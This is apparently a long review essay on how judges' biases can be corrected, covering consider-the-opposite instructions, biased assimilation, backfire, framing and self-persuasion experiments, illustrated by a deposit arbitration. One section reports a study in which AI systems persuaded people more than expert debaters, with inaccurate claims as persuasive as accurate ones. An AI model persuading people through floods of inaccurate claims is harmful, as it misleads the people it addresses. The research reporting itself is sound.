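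Auditors show the opposite bias when they judge whether a company is a going concern, meaning that it is likely to stay in business. In *Eliminating recency with self-review*, Ashton and Kennedy (2002) found that junior auditors gave too much weight to the most recent evidence, and that a simple procedure for reviewing their own judgments eliminated this recency effect. Auditors who used the procedure were also less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their own assessment of the company. Experience may not replace such a procedure. *Are Spanish auditors skeptical in going concern evaluations?* reports recency among 81 auditors and 104 postgraduate students, and experience did not reduce it. Those who saw the favourable evidence last were more confident in the company and issued milder reports.

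Judges can take notes or review their own work without producing a counterargument. Order effects may arise largely because judges lose track of some of the evidence. If so, anything that makes them review all of it should help. If the arbitrator heard the tenant last, rereading her notes on the landlord's photographs might help her as much as writing three objections. An experimenter who compared consider-the-opposite only with doing nothing would credit it with the benefits of paying attention. The quiz experiment had a better control group, because the people in it also stopped to write one supporting reason and gained nothing from doing so.

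The evidence on framing effects is more limited. In one auditing experiment, participants wrote supporting and opposing arguments to guard against bias, but the experimenter found no sign that this changed the influence of framing. The exercise also created an order effect, because the arguments that participants wrote first had more weight. The order of a list of pros and cons can therefore bias a judge, and a judge who chooses the order herself will probably start with the side she favours.

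The wording of the question may also affect which reasons people look for. The volunteers in the first quiz experiment gave an average of 18.3 reasons for the various answers and 13.4 reasons against them, and they rated the supporting reasons as stronger. Koriat and colleagues suspected that the task encouraged this by telling people to choose the correct answer. If people had to pick the incorrect answer, which is logically the same task, they might think of more reasons against. Koriat and colleagues proposed testing this with statements such as "gazpacho soup is served hot" and "gazpacho soup is not served hot", but they didn't run the test. The arbitrator could ask "May the landlord keep the deposit?" or "Must the landlord return the deposit?" A yes to one is a no to the other, but the first may make her think of the bill and the photographs, and the second may make her think of the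 age of the floor. A consider-the-opposite instruction might help simply by making her ask both.

### Whether the alternative has to be the opposite

The examples so far have two possible answers, so the only alternative to the judge's view is its opposite. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, used events with more than two possible outcomes to test whether the opposite has an effect that other alternatives don't. They started from explanation bias, in which people who explain why something might happen then think it more likely, even though they know it is hypothetical. In an earlier experiment, people read a psychiatric patient's case history, explained why a later event such as suicide might happen, and then thought that event more likely. Like self-persuasion, this happens whether or not the explanation is true.

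Explaining a second outcome reduces the bias, but Hirt and Markman pointed out that earlier experimenters had mostly recorded only the final judgments, which fit several accounts of why this happens. Their example is a child with special needs who joins an ordinary class and may then do better, worse or the same. Suppose one group explains how the child might do better, another explains how the child might do worse, and both then explain how nothing might change. The table shows what each account predicts.

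| What people do after the second explanation | Their forecasts for the child | Their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two outcomes they explained | More optimistic in the group that explained an improvement | High |
| Become confused and choose the middle of the scale | The same in both groups, at the midpoint | Low |
| Go on to imagine other outcomes | The same in both groups, at whichever outcome is easiest to imagine | High |

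Hirt and Markman's first two studies supported the last account. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when that outcome wasn't the opposite of the first, because people went on to consider further possibilities they hadn't been asked to explain. In their third study, the benefit depended on how plausible people found the alternative.

This should encourage a judge who can't think of the decisive counterargument. Suppose the arbitrator believes that the tenant made the stain and has to explain how a previous tenant might have made it. That explanation may be wrong, but it could lead her to wonder about the pipes or the flat upstairs, and then to ask whether there had been a leak. A far-fetched alternative, such as the landlord staining his own floor to keep $1,200, would probably not prompt these questions and might leave her thinking that the obvious explanation is the only good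 one.

### How many counterarguments to ask for

Sanna and colleagues tested whether listing more counterarguments does more to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once one knows it. Students read about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some also read that the British had won, and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

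In the second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely the result would have seemed to them if they hadn't known it. Students who didn't know the result gave the winner a 48% chance on average. Those who knew it and listed nothing said 58%, which is the usual hindsight bias. Those who listed two alternatives said 54%, and those who had to list ten said 68%. Asking for ten clearly made the bias worse. Asking for two had no demonstrable benefit, because 54% did not differ significantly from 58%.

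Students who had to list ten alternatives ended up 10 points further from the uninformed estimate than students who made no list. They managed 8.8 alternatives on average, and the last few were probably poor, but weak alternatives should only have left them where they would have been without a list. The metacognitive account attributes the shift to the difficulty of the task, which the ten-item group rated at 6 out of 7 and the two-item group at 3. Across both groups, students who found the task harder also thought the result more predictable (a correlation of .78), although this partly repeats the difference between the groups. The first experiment, with 56 students, gave a similar result, but each group in these experiments had only about 20 students.

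This is hard to reconcile with the first quiz experiment, in which people had to write down every reason they could find and their calibration improved markedly. One possible explanation is that they weren't given a number of reasons to reach, so they couldn't fall short. They wrote about three reasons per question, counting both sides, and could then stop. The car experts had no target either. They gave an average of 2.7 arguments against the high figure and 1.3 against the low one, and their estimates still moved in the right direction. "Write down every reason you can think of" might therefore be safer than "write down ten reasons", even for a judge who would think of only four under either instruction. None of these experiments compared the two instructions directly.

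The effect of the number of counterarguments also seems to depend on a person's need for cognition, which is roughly how much they enjoy thinking hard. In two experiments, with 392 and 210 participants, Walter and Cohen (2019, *When less is more and more is less*) had people read a personal story in favour of physician-assisted suicide and list two or seven counterarguments. Among people low in need for cognition, listing seven led to less favourable attitudes towards assisted suicide than listing two, while among people high in it, listing seven led to more favourable attitudes.

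These participants argued against someone else's message, not a verdict of their own, so the finding may not fully apply to judges. If it does, a long list of counterarguments is riskiest for people who like to think things through, presumably including arbitrators. An instruction that works on the average participant could then backfire on people who judge real cases.

### Training and a registered test

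Van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020), in *'Consider the Opposite'*, tested whether people who learn to consider the opposite on one kind of problem also do better on other kinds. Their study had 132 university students and a preregistered analysis plan. Most of the students watched a video about the technique, and some also practised it on problems involving confirmation bias, the tendency to attend to information that fits one's beliefs. Students who got feedback on their practice did better on later problems of the same kind than students who got none, whether the feedback included a worked example or only the right answer. But no group did better than the others on problems that involved different biases. It is therefore safer to assume that an arbitrator who learns the technique on one kind of case will still need a reminder on the next.

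The most serious challenge to consider-the-opposite is a 2023 registered report, a study whose methods the journal approved before the results were known. It compared consider-the-opposite with teaching people about bias and with a technique based on social norms. Without any intervention, participants preferred to read material that agreed with them and showed biased assimilation when they evaluated evidence. The social-norms technique reduced the one-sided reading, but there was little evidence that consider-the-opposite did. None of the three significantly reduced biased assimilation.

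This conflicts directly with the 1984 report by Lord and colleagues that the technique reduced biased assimilation, one of the two findings that made consider-the-opposite well known. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the technique has no effect, and details of the instructions or the issues may explain part of the disagreement. Still, a registered report is published whether or not the technique works, so it is less likely than the older experiments to be a lucky success. Its result is weaker evidence about quiz answers and car prices, where people had no ideology to defend. The arbitrator's leaning is probably closer to those cases if she formed it ten minutes ago from a few photographs, and closer to the registered report if she has believed for years that tenants wreck floors.

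## Experiments in which judges are given the opposing case

An arbitrator who hears the tenant doesn't have to discover the leak herself, which removes the main weakness of consider-the-opposite. But she may discount what she hears. Researchers have looked for this discount (*d* in the earlier model) by asking people how good an opposing argument is and by checking whether it changes their opinion. People look much more stubborn on the first measure than on the second.

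### Low marks for unwelcome evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the classic experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and invited back 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. For each study, students first saw a card with only the result, then a second card with the method and some criticisms of it. They rated how well conducted and how convincing each study was, from −8 to 8.

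Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online with 118 people. The table shows how convincing each group found the two studies, using figures from the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

| | Supporters, 1979 | Critics, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Critics, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
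| Study finding that the death penalty deters murder | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Study finding that it does not | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

In both experiments, each group preferred the study that supported its own side by 2 to 4 points, although everyone had read the same material. This is biased assimilation, and it is not limited to the 48 students tested in the 1970s.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how people judge unwelcome arguments. They proposed that any argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind, and that readers deliberately search memory for something to undermine the argument only if its conclusion clashes with those beliefs. A rival explanation is that people know more facts that support their own side. Both explanations predict biased ratings, but only the first clearly predicts that people will take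 longer over arguments they dislike and have more to say about them.

In their first experiment, 54 students at the University of Michigan read fourteen short arguments, one for each side of seven issues. One argument was that the death penalty should not be abolished because executing a person ensures he or she will never commit another crime. The instructions were to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether it was true. On five of the seven issues, students with strong views still rated the argument against their view about half as strong as the argument for it, and they spent longer reading the opposing argument. They then had three minutes per issue to list their thoughts about one side's conclusion. On the same five issues, students who disagreed with the conclusion wrote many more refutations than those who agreed. On the other two issues, death sentences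 for minors and blood alcohol checks, ratings and reading times did not differ reliably.

In the quiz experiment by Koriat and colleagues, one person in six failed to write a proper objection to their own answer. Edwards and Smith's students had no such trouble objecting to other people's arguments, as Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts. The tenant's speech will make the arbitrator think harder, but many of her thoughts may defend the landlord.

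The students rated unwelcome arguments about half as strong as welcome ones, but this doesn't establish that *d* is 0.5, because they may also have overrated the welcome arguments. Suppose an impartial reader would give two arguments 3 points each, and a biased reader gives the welcome one 4 and the unwelcome one 2. The second rating is half the first, but she has discounted the unwelcome argument by a third and inflated the welcome one by the same amount. The main results come from students who had chosen the extreme points of the opinion scale. Among students with moderate views, the ratings leaned the same way for all fourteen arguments, but the correlation with prior belief was significant for only four. Edwards and Smith also found that the size and form of the bias depended on whether a belief came with emotional conviction. An arbitrator who formed her view ten minutes ago probably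 resembles the moderates, unless she has strong feelings from an experience such as having her own flat wrecked by a tenant.

### Movement despite the low marks

Lord, Ross and Lepper became famous for a stronger claim, that reading evidence on both sides made people's views more extreme. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to it, and critics said they had become 1.7 points less favourable. Even the study that opposed their view seemed to push people away from its conclusion, by 0.7 points among supporters and 0.9 among critics. Researchers call this backfire or backlash. If it were common, an opponent might do better to say nothing.

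At first, however, when the students had seen only the unwelcome result and not the method or the criticisms, both groups reported small shifts towards it. The details may have created resistance by giving them something to argue with. But people in the replication barely shifted towards the unwelcome result before seeing the details, so there was little for the details to reverse.

The backfire claim has two other problems. The students estimated how much their own views had changed, which people may not be good at. And everyone read both studies, so there was no control group to show what the students would have said without the evidence. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that biased ratings of evidence were associated with larger self-reported changes of attitude. But Guess and Coppock report that no replication has found polarisation by comparing people's opinions before and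 after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent. They also pointed out that some apparent polarisation is initially neutral people forming a position, rather than moderates becoming extremists.

Guess and Coppock fixed the design by randomly varying which information people saw. The table shows some of their results for people who received information against their initial view. Participant numbers are as corrected in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

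| Issue | Information | Effect on supporters | Effect on critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter gun laws (2,122 people) | Graphs from an invented study of US states | Support fell by 7 percentage points | Support rose by 2 points (not significant) |
| A higher minimum wage (1,169 people) | Two videos arguing for the same side | Preferred wage fell by $1.70 | Preferred wage rose by $0.60 (weak evidence) |
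| The death penalty (686 people) | Invented research reports | Each unwelcome report lowered belief in deterrence by 0.36 points out of 7 | Each unwelcome report raised it by 0.31 points |

The gun-control experiment took place within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, when one might expect people to be most stubborn. Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction the information supported, but only 11 were statistically significant at the usual level. The graphs had no detectable effect on a combined scale of gun-control opinions. Some of these results are therefore evidence that the information had very little effect, rather than that it persuaded people.

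The death-penalty experiment also showed that a belief can change more than the opinion based on it. Replacing two reports against deterrence with two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and critics of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty rose by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among critics, and the critics' shift could easily be due to chance. A critic can accept that executions deter murder and still think they are wrong. Similarly, the arbitrator may come to believe there was a leak and still think the tenant should have mopped it up.

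Other researchers had reported backfire when people received factual corrections. In a 2010 study by Nyhan and Reifler, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues where backfire should be most likely, but found no backfire. They did describe some bias in an interview with Poynter (2016), saying that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side, but that most were willing to move at least part of the way towards a correction whichever side it favoured.

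In a summary also titled *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Flynn and Li relate these results to the idea that people avoid the mental effort of arguing with a correction. Edwards and Smith's students made that effort readily, but they had strong views and had been asked to evaluate arguments. Evaluating arguments is also an arbitrator's task, so she may argue back more than someone who reads a correction in a survey.

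Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that groups who disagree generally respond to information in the same direction and by about the same small amount. An argument for immigration makes both supporters and critics of immigration slightly more favourable to it, and an argument against it makes both slightly less favourable. Coppock pictures the two groups' opinions as parallel lines, which have the same slope but stay far apart.

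If this is right, a judge's leaning adds little to *d*, because people who dislike a conclusion change their views as much as people who like it. But *d* could still be large, since both groups could be ignoring half of what they hear. The two groups' shifts are also only roughly equal. In the death-penalty experiment, supporters' attitudes changed more in response to the reports than critics' did.

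### How a poor argument can change a mind

People can rate an argument as weak and still move towards it. The simplest explanation is that they discount the argument but still give it some weight, as long as *d* is below 1.

A low rating may even be reasonable. Suppose the arbitrator is 90% sure that the tenant caused the stain, and the tenant produces a report from a plumber who blames the pipes. She thinks there is an even chance that this plumber is competent. A competent plumber always finds the true cause, and an incompetent one might as well toss a coin. If the tenant did cause the stain, the plumber would blame the pipes only if he were incompetent and the coin fell that way, which has a probability of 0.25. If the pipes caused it, the probability of such a report is 0.75. By Bayes' rule, her confidence that the tenant caused the stain becomes

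(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75

Her confidence that the tenant is to blame has fallen from 90% to 75%. Her confidence that the plumber is competent has also fallen, to 17%. If he had blamed the tenant, it would have been 64%. She has used the evidence exactly as she should, but an observer who saw only her ratings of the plumber would call her biased.

Biased ratings are therefore poor evidence that a judge is immune to argument. Guess and Coppock likewise note in their appendix that people can update their beliefs in response to evidence or sources they rate as poor. Edwards and Smith's students are harder to defend in this way. A report on a stain can be more or less trustworthy, but the students only had to say how well a conclusion followed from a stated premise. Whether they liked the conclusion should have made little difference to their answer.

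The calculation also shows why an experimenter should measure the verdict as well as the rating. An arbitrator who writes "I did not find the plumber's report persuasive" may still have moved their verdict 15 points because of it.

### Resistance to the person who argues

Most of these experiments presented the opposing case as a report or a news item, but the tenant is a person who wants his money back. Guess and Coppock concede that people who calmly read about a study might react differently when arguing with an opponent, and they speculate that backlash could appear where the two sides routinely insult each other. Their results are therefore better evidence about how people respond to unwelcome information than about how they respond to an opponent.

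Reactive devaluation is the tendency to rate the same offer lower when it comes from an adversary. In the best-known demonstration, during the Cold War, Americans thought the same nuclear disarmament proposal was much less favourable to their country if they heard that Mikhail Gorbachev had made it than if they heard that Ronald Reagan had. But a deal that an adversary proposes is probably good for him, so it is sensible to be wary of it. A judge has less reason to discount an argument that she can check for herself, such as the tenant's remark about the undated photographs.

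The minimum-wage experiment gives some indirect evidence that partisan speakers can persuade the other side. One of the videos in favour of a higher wage featured Robert Reich, a former US Secretary of Labor and prominent left-leaning figure. Critics of a higher wage who watched his video and another on the same side ended up 0.77 points more favourable, on a seven-point scale, than critics who watched one video from each side. Nobody heard a neutral presenter give Reich's speech, so the experiment can't show how much of his argument critics discounted because it came from him. Guess and Coppock also cite a study of political rumours in which Berinsky found that cues about a partisan source's credibility could prevent backlash.

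Reactance is even harder to separate from ordinary disagreement. Researchers have suspected something like it since at least 1944, when Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet described voters who resented what they read or heard and moved the other way. Communication researchers now usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about a message, and Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of such experiments supported treating the two as parts of one response. But Edwards and Smith's students had many negative thoughts about arguments nobody was pressing on them. A high score could therefore mean that the arbitrator feels the tenant is pushing her, or only that she disagrees with him, so her anger is a better clue to reactance than her counterarguments.

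More worryingly, Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting misperceptions about vaccines could make wary people *less* willing to vaccinate, and a later study found the same effect with a myth about the flu vaccine. Wood and Porter note that people in these studies did accept the corrections. Reactance might explain why they became less willing, although the corrections may also have prompted them to think of other worries about vaccines. Either way, an experimenter who asked only whether people believed the correction would have counted it as a success.

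### Competing descriptions of the same facts

An opponent can reduce a framing effect by describing the case differently, without adding any information. Americans are more supportive of public spending when survey questions use the phrase "assistance to the poor" than when they use "welfare". Someone who hears both phrases may notice that they refer to much the same thing.

James Druckman tested this in 2004 with the standard problems that psychologists use to produce framing effects. Some people read only one description of a problem, while others also read the opposite description, which often eliminated the effect. In 2007, Dennis Chong and Druckman reported less encouraging results from experiments on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to rally. Competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it, and a frame's strength mattered more than how often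 people encountered it. Repeating a weak counterframe is therefore unlikely to cancel a strong frame.

Chong and Druckman found in 2010 that competing messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave too much weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who processed the information more deliberately kept the opinion they had formed first.

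Suppose the landlord says he "recovered the cost of repairs" and the tenant says he "kept my savings". If the arbitrator hears both on the same afternoon, the two descriptions may cancel out. If the tenant replies by letter three weeks later, his description may sway her more because it is fresher. But if she took careful notes and made up her mind at the first hearing, his letter may have little effect. Delay can turn a framing effect into an order effect whose direction depends on the judge. Giving her both descriptions side by side would be safer.

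Even when the tenant's counterframing sways the judge, it corrects the bias only if his slant is about as strong as the landlord's. If "kept my savings" is the more vivid phrase, the judge may end up biased towards the tenant instead. An experimenter can detect this by including a third group that reads a plain description, such as "did not return the deposit". Comparing only the landlord's description with the combined version would show that the tenant had changed the verdict, but not whether he had moved it too far.

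### AI systems as the source

An arbitrator might be less suspicious of an AI system that argues for the tenant than of the tenant, because the AI has no deposit to recover. But she might be more suspicious if she knows that its developers trained it to win arguments. The largest recent test of AI persuasion shows how much such a system can change people's views, but it doesn't settle whether she would be more or less suspicious of it.

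*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI arguing for it. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included crowd workers, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies and researched them for about eight hours. The table shows how much each group changed people's ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

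| Persuader | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to different groups of humans. Arguing with a stranger in a chat window is much closer to facing a live opponent than seeing a graph in a survey is, so this is better evidence than the earlier experiments that people move towards an opponent's arguments. But these people had no verdict to defend in public, and nobody was arguing for their original side.

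The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

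In the earlier model, more claims could mean a larger *s*, the true force of the case, or a smaller *d*, because long and rapid messages leave the listener less time to think of objections. If the second were the main reason for the AI's larger effect, Hackenburg and colleagues would have expected that effect to fade faster than the human persuaders' effect, since people hold less firmly to opinions they haven't examined closely. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The fading hardly matters for an arbitrator who rules the same day.

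A less reassuring explanation is that the judge gives the AI's case more weight than it deserves, and *d* is negative. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". An AI opponent like this would change many judges' minds, but these results don't suggest that wrong judges would switch more often than right ones.

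Participants also weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Some may have guessed, but the experiments mainly measure the effect of what the AI wrote, with little or no effect from its reputation. A judge who knows that an AI wrote the tenant's case could discount it. Hackenburg and colleagues think the evidence for such discounting is weak so far, and they cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

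That suggests people don't dismiss arguments merely because an AI wrote them. It doesn't show that they trust an AI more than a human adversary, because the label "written by AI" doesn't identify which side the AI is on. To test this, an experimenter could give four groups of arbitrators the same reply and tell each group that it came from a different source: the tenant, an AI working for the tenant, a neutral person, or a neutral AI. If the tenant's AI persuaded no better than the tenant, and both did worse than the neutral sources, then arbitrators would be reacting to the source's stake in the outcome, and having an AI argue for the tenant would not make the reply more persuasive.

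## Experiments that compare producing an argument with receiving it

The experiments on self-generated counterarguments used quiz questions and a dented car, while those on supplied arguments used gun laws and the death penalty, so comparing their results is weak evidence on whether the arbitrator should write her own objections or listen to the tenant. A few experimenters have tested both methods in one study. Most of them were studying how persuasion works rather than how to correct a biased judge, so we have to check what they held equal before concluding that a result favors either method.

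### Speakers and listeners

Irving Janis and Bert King published an early comparison in 1954. Students met in small groups, and each gave a talk on one topic from an outline the experimenters had written, then listened to the others' talks on the remaining topics. Speakers and listeners therefore got roughly the same arguments. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the talk's conclusion than the listeners' did. The third topic showed no clear difference, and its speakers seemed to have stuck more closely to the outline.

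This made King and Janis suspect that improvising was the important factor, and in 1956 they tested the idea with a script about students' prospects of being drafted into the army. Some students read the script silently, some read it aloud, and some read it and then gave a talk without it. The improvisers changed their opinions most, while reading aloud had no advantage over reading silently. The improvisers were less pleased with how they had performed, so pride in a good speech probably doesn't explain the result.

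Both experiments controlled the source material but not the arguments people ended up with. Suppose the arbitrator gets the tenant's notes and has to deliver his speech. She might leave out a point she finds silly and add that the landlord's photographs have no dates. If giving the speech convinces her more than reading the notes convinces a colleague, the reason may simply be that her speech makes a better case than the notes.

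Greenwald wrote in 1968 that most research had found this kind of role playing more persuasive than passively receiving a message, though he acknowledged that some reviewers thought the evidence was equivocal.

### The yoked design

Greenwald and his colleague Rosita Albert tested about 180 students using a yoked design, which rules out better speeches as an explanation. They randomly assigned each student to argue that a university education should be general (liberal arts) or specialised (career preparation). The student improvised five arguments in answer to five neutrally worded questions, and spent about as long studying a set of arguments for the opposite side that another student had improvised.

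Every set of arguments was therefore used twice, once on the student who had written it and once on a stranger, so across the whole sample the arguments students produced were exactly as good as those they received. If producing an argument made no difference, the effects of the two sets should have cancelled out.

After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, students' opinions leaned towards the side they had argued for. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant and works out at about 0.4 standard deviations. Students also remembered far more of their own arguments than of the stranger's and rated their own as more original.

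The difference in memory was much bigger than the difference in opinion, but it may not have caused the opinion change. In Greenwald's foreign-aid experiment, students who had memorised one side's arguments and forgotten the other's ended up with the same opinions as everyone else. The originality ratings don't explain much either, because an argument can be original and still be bad. Greenwald admitted that the experiment couldn't show why people's own arguments had worked better.

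It also can't show whether students gave too much weight to their own arguments (*m* above 1 in the earlier model) or too little to the stranger's (*d* above 0). Let both sets of arguments have force *s*. A student then moves towards the side he or she argued for by

*ms* − (1 − *d*)*s* = (*m* + *d* − 1)*s*

If students inflated their own arguments by a fifth (*m* = 1.2, *d* = 0), they would move by 0.2*s*. If they weighed their own arguments correctly but discounted the stranger's by a fifth (*m* = 1, *d* = 0.2), they would also move by 0.2*s*. The arbitrator would give her own three objections too much weight in the first case and the tenant's arguments too little in the second. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by having another group of students only read both sets of arguments, and asking a few impartial readers how far each set should move the students.

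The two sets of arguments were equally good on average, but they may also have differed in how well they suited the student reading them. A student may know which arguments work on someone like herself, a possibility called hand-tailoring, whereas a stranger's arguments suited the stranger. This makes it harder to tell whether the act of producing an argument persuades people. It matters less for a practical comparison, since an arbitrator who writes her own objections would also get objections that suit her.

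### Expecting to argue the other side

The students had also agreed to argue for one side, which may have changed their opinions before they wrote anything. *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) tested this possibility. Fifty students gave their own view on general versus specialised education and learned which side they would have to defend in an essay. They then judged whether each of ten short arguments, five for each side, was valid, and the experiment ended before they wrote the essay. Another 48 students judged the same arguments without expecting to write anything.

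The scores in the table run from −10, for someone who accepted every argument for general education and rejected every argument against it, to +10 for the reverse. The last column is the difference in score between students who started on opposite sides.

| What students expected to do | Started in favour of general education | Started in favour of specialised education | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
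| Defend their own view | −3.87 | 4.08 | 7.95 |
| Write nothing | −3.44 | 2.00 | 5.44 |
| Defend the opposite view | 0.00 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Students normally judged arguments by whether they agreed with them, which is the biased assimilation that Lord, Ross and Lepper later made famous. Most of this bias disappeared among students who expected to defend the opposite view. Each of the four essay groups had only 10 to 15 students, and Greenwald tested the control students afterwards instead of assigning them at random. But an earlier experiment with 66 students had given a similar result.

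The effect on opinions was weaker. On a 20-point scale, students who had favoured general education and expected to argue for specialisation ended up 2.6 points closer to specialisation than control students who shared their starting view. Students who had favoured specialisation and expected to argue against it moved by 0.2 points.

If an assignment alone can do this, part of the advantage in the yoked experiment may come from the assignment. Telling an arbitrator before the tenant speaks that she will have to write up his case might then make her listen to him more fairly, even if she is bad at thinking of objections and writes it up poorly. Greenwald warned that the open-mindedness may extend only to arguments people haven't already learned to reject. An arbitrator who has heard fifty tenants argue that floors wear out has probably learned to reject that argument, so the assignment may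 not make her more open to it.

When an experiment compares people who write arguments with people who read them, the readers have usually been producing arguments too. In a series of experiments that Dallas Cullen ran under Greenwald's supervision, students read about 250 words containing twelve arguments for specialised education and immediately listed their thoughts on the subject. Most of these thoughts were neither taken from the message nor reactions to it. In the one experiment that measured opinions beforehand, with 48 students, these independent thoughts predicted later opinions even after allowing for earlier ones (a correlation of .39), while thoughts taken from the message hardly did (.06). The comparison is a little unfair, because nearly all the thoughts taken from the message supported specialisation and so had less room to vary.

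### Fifteen minutes of preparation and an hour of opposition

The debaters in *Self-Persuasion* had 15 minutes to prepare arguments for a randomly assigned side, then heard the other side's arguments in the debate. At four competitions, 473 debaters filled in 4,854 surveys about 19 motions. The researchers surveyed them just before the first speech and again right after the debate, so the first survey measures the effect of preparing a case and the second shows how that effect changed after an hour of skilled opposition.

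In the surveys, debaters estimated how likely certain facts were to be true. One motion was that the debaters should regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. It would be convenient for the side supporting this motion if more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, so their opinion of their own speaking did not affect the estimate. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning money.

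By the time they began to speak, debaters on opposite sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation on both measures. That is about a fifth of the average effect in laboratory studies. The evidence of self-persuasion was weak when debaters divided money between two charities.

The hour of debate did not noticeably shrink these gaps. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed slightly and the other two widened slightly, though the data can't rule out modest changes. The debaters had been listening, because they counted more arguments for the other side afterwards than before, but they didn't become less convinced of their own.

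The debaters were still advocates while they listened, with speeches to give and judges to impress, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems for producing arguments over receiving them. Debaters with different politics also disagreed about the motions before the debate, but nobody had assigned them to defend those differences, and that gap narrowed over the hour. An arbitrator's leaning is probably more like a political opinion she isn't defending than like an assigned side, so the tenant has a better chance of persuading her than the opposing team had of persuading the debaters.

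Some of the self-persuasion in the same surveys arose because debaters spent their preparation time collecting arguments for their own side, and then seem to have treated those arguments as a fair sample. Offering ten times as much money for accuracy did not detectably reduce the effect on factual beliefs. That effect was smaller among more experienced and more successful debaters, though they were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Consider-the-opposite carries the same risk. An arbitrator told to list reasons against the landlord may write three, then forget when she counts them that she was not asked for any in his favor.

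### People's own arguments under another name

Producing arguments may also persuade people because they don't check their own work. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by disguising people's own arguments as somebody else's.

The experimenters gave 237 people five logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to choose an answer and explain it. Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and what was supposedly another participant's answer and explanation. They could change their answer. On one problem, the experimenters presented the person's own answer and explanation as the other participant's, and the "reminder" showed an answer the person had never given.

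Forty-seven percent of the participants reported noticing nothing. Of these, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when it defended a wrong answer (66%) than when it defended a right one (41%). In a second experiment with 174 people, the rejection rates were 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

In the second experiment, participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Only 14% changed their answer, and participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). Writing an argument for an answer therefore did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas reading the same argument as a stranger's did.

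This effect may be smaller than it appears. Discover Magazine's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the researchers excluded people who noticed the trick, and that these people tended to be better at the problems. The rest may not have been paying much attention. But inattention alone would not explain why they rejected more arguments for wrong answers than for right ones.

In the first experiment, right answers on the switched problem rose from 41% to about 63% among those who missed the trick, but only about 12 points of that gain came from telling good arguments from bad. The false reminder showed the correct answer to everyone who had been wrong, and a wrong answer to everyone who had been right. Since most had been wrong, anyone who went along with the reminder was more likely to gain than to lose. If people had rejected 56% of their arguments at random, accuracy would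 still have risen to 51%.

The same level of scrutiny would make a better judge less accurate. Suppose 80% of participants had started with the right answer, and 41% of them had then abandoned it, along with 66% of those who started with a wrong answer. Under the formula that relates switching to accuracy, accuracy would have dropped from 80% to about 60%. People were stricter and more discerning with arguments they took to be someone else's, but they also rejected two in five of their own arguments for correct answers.

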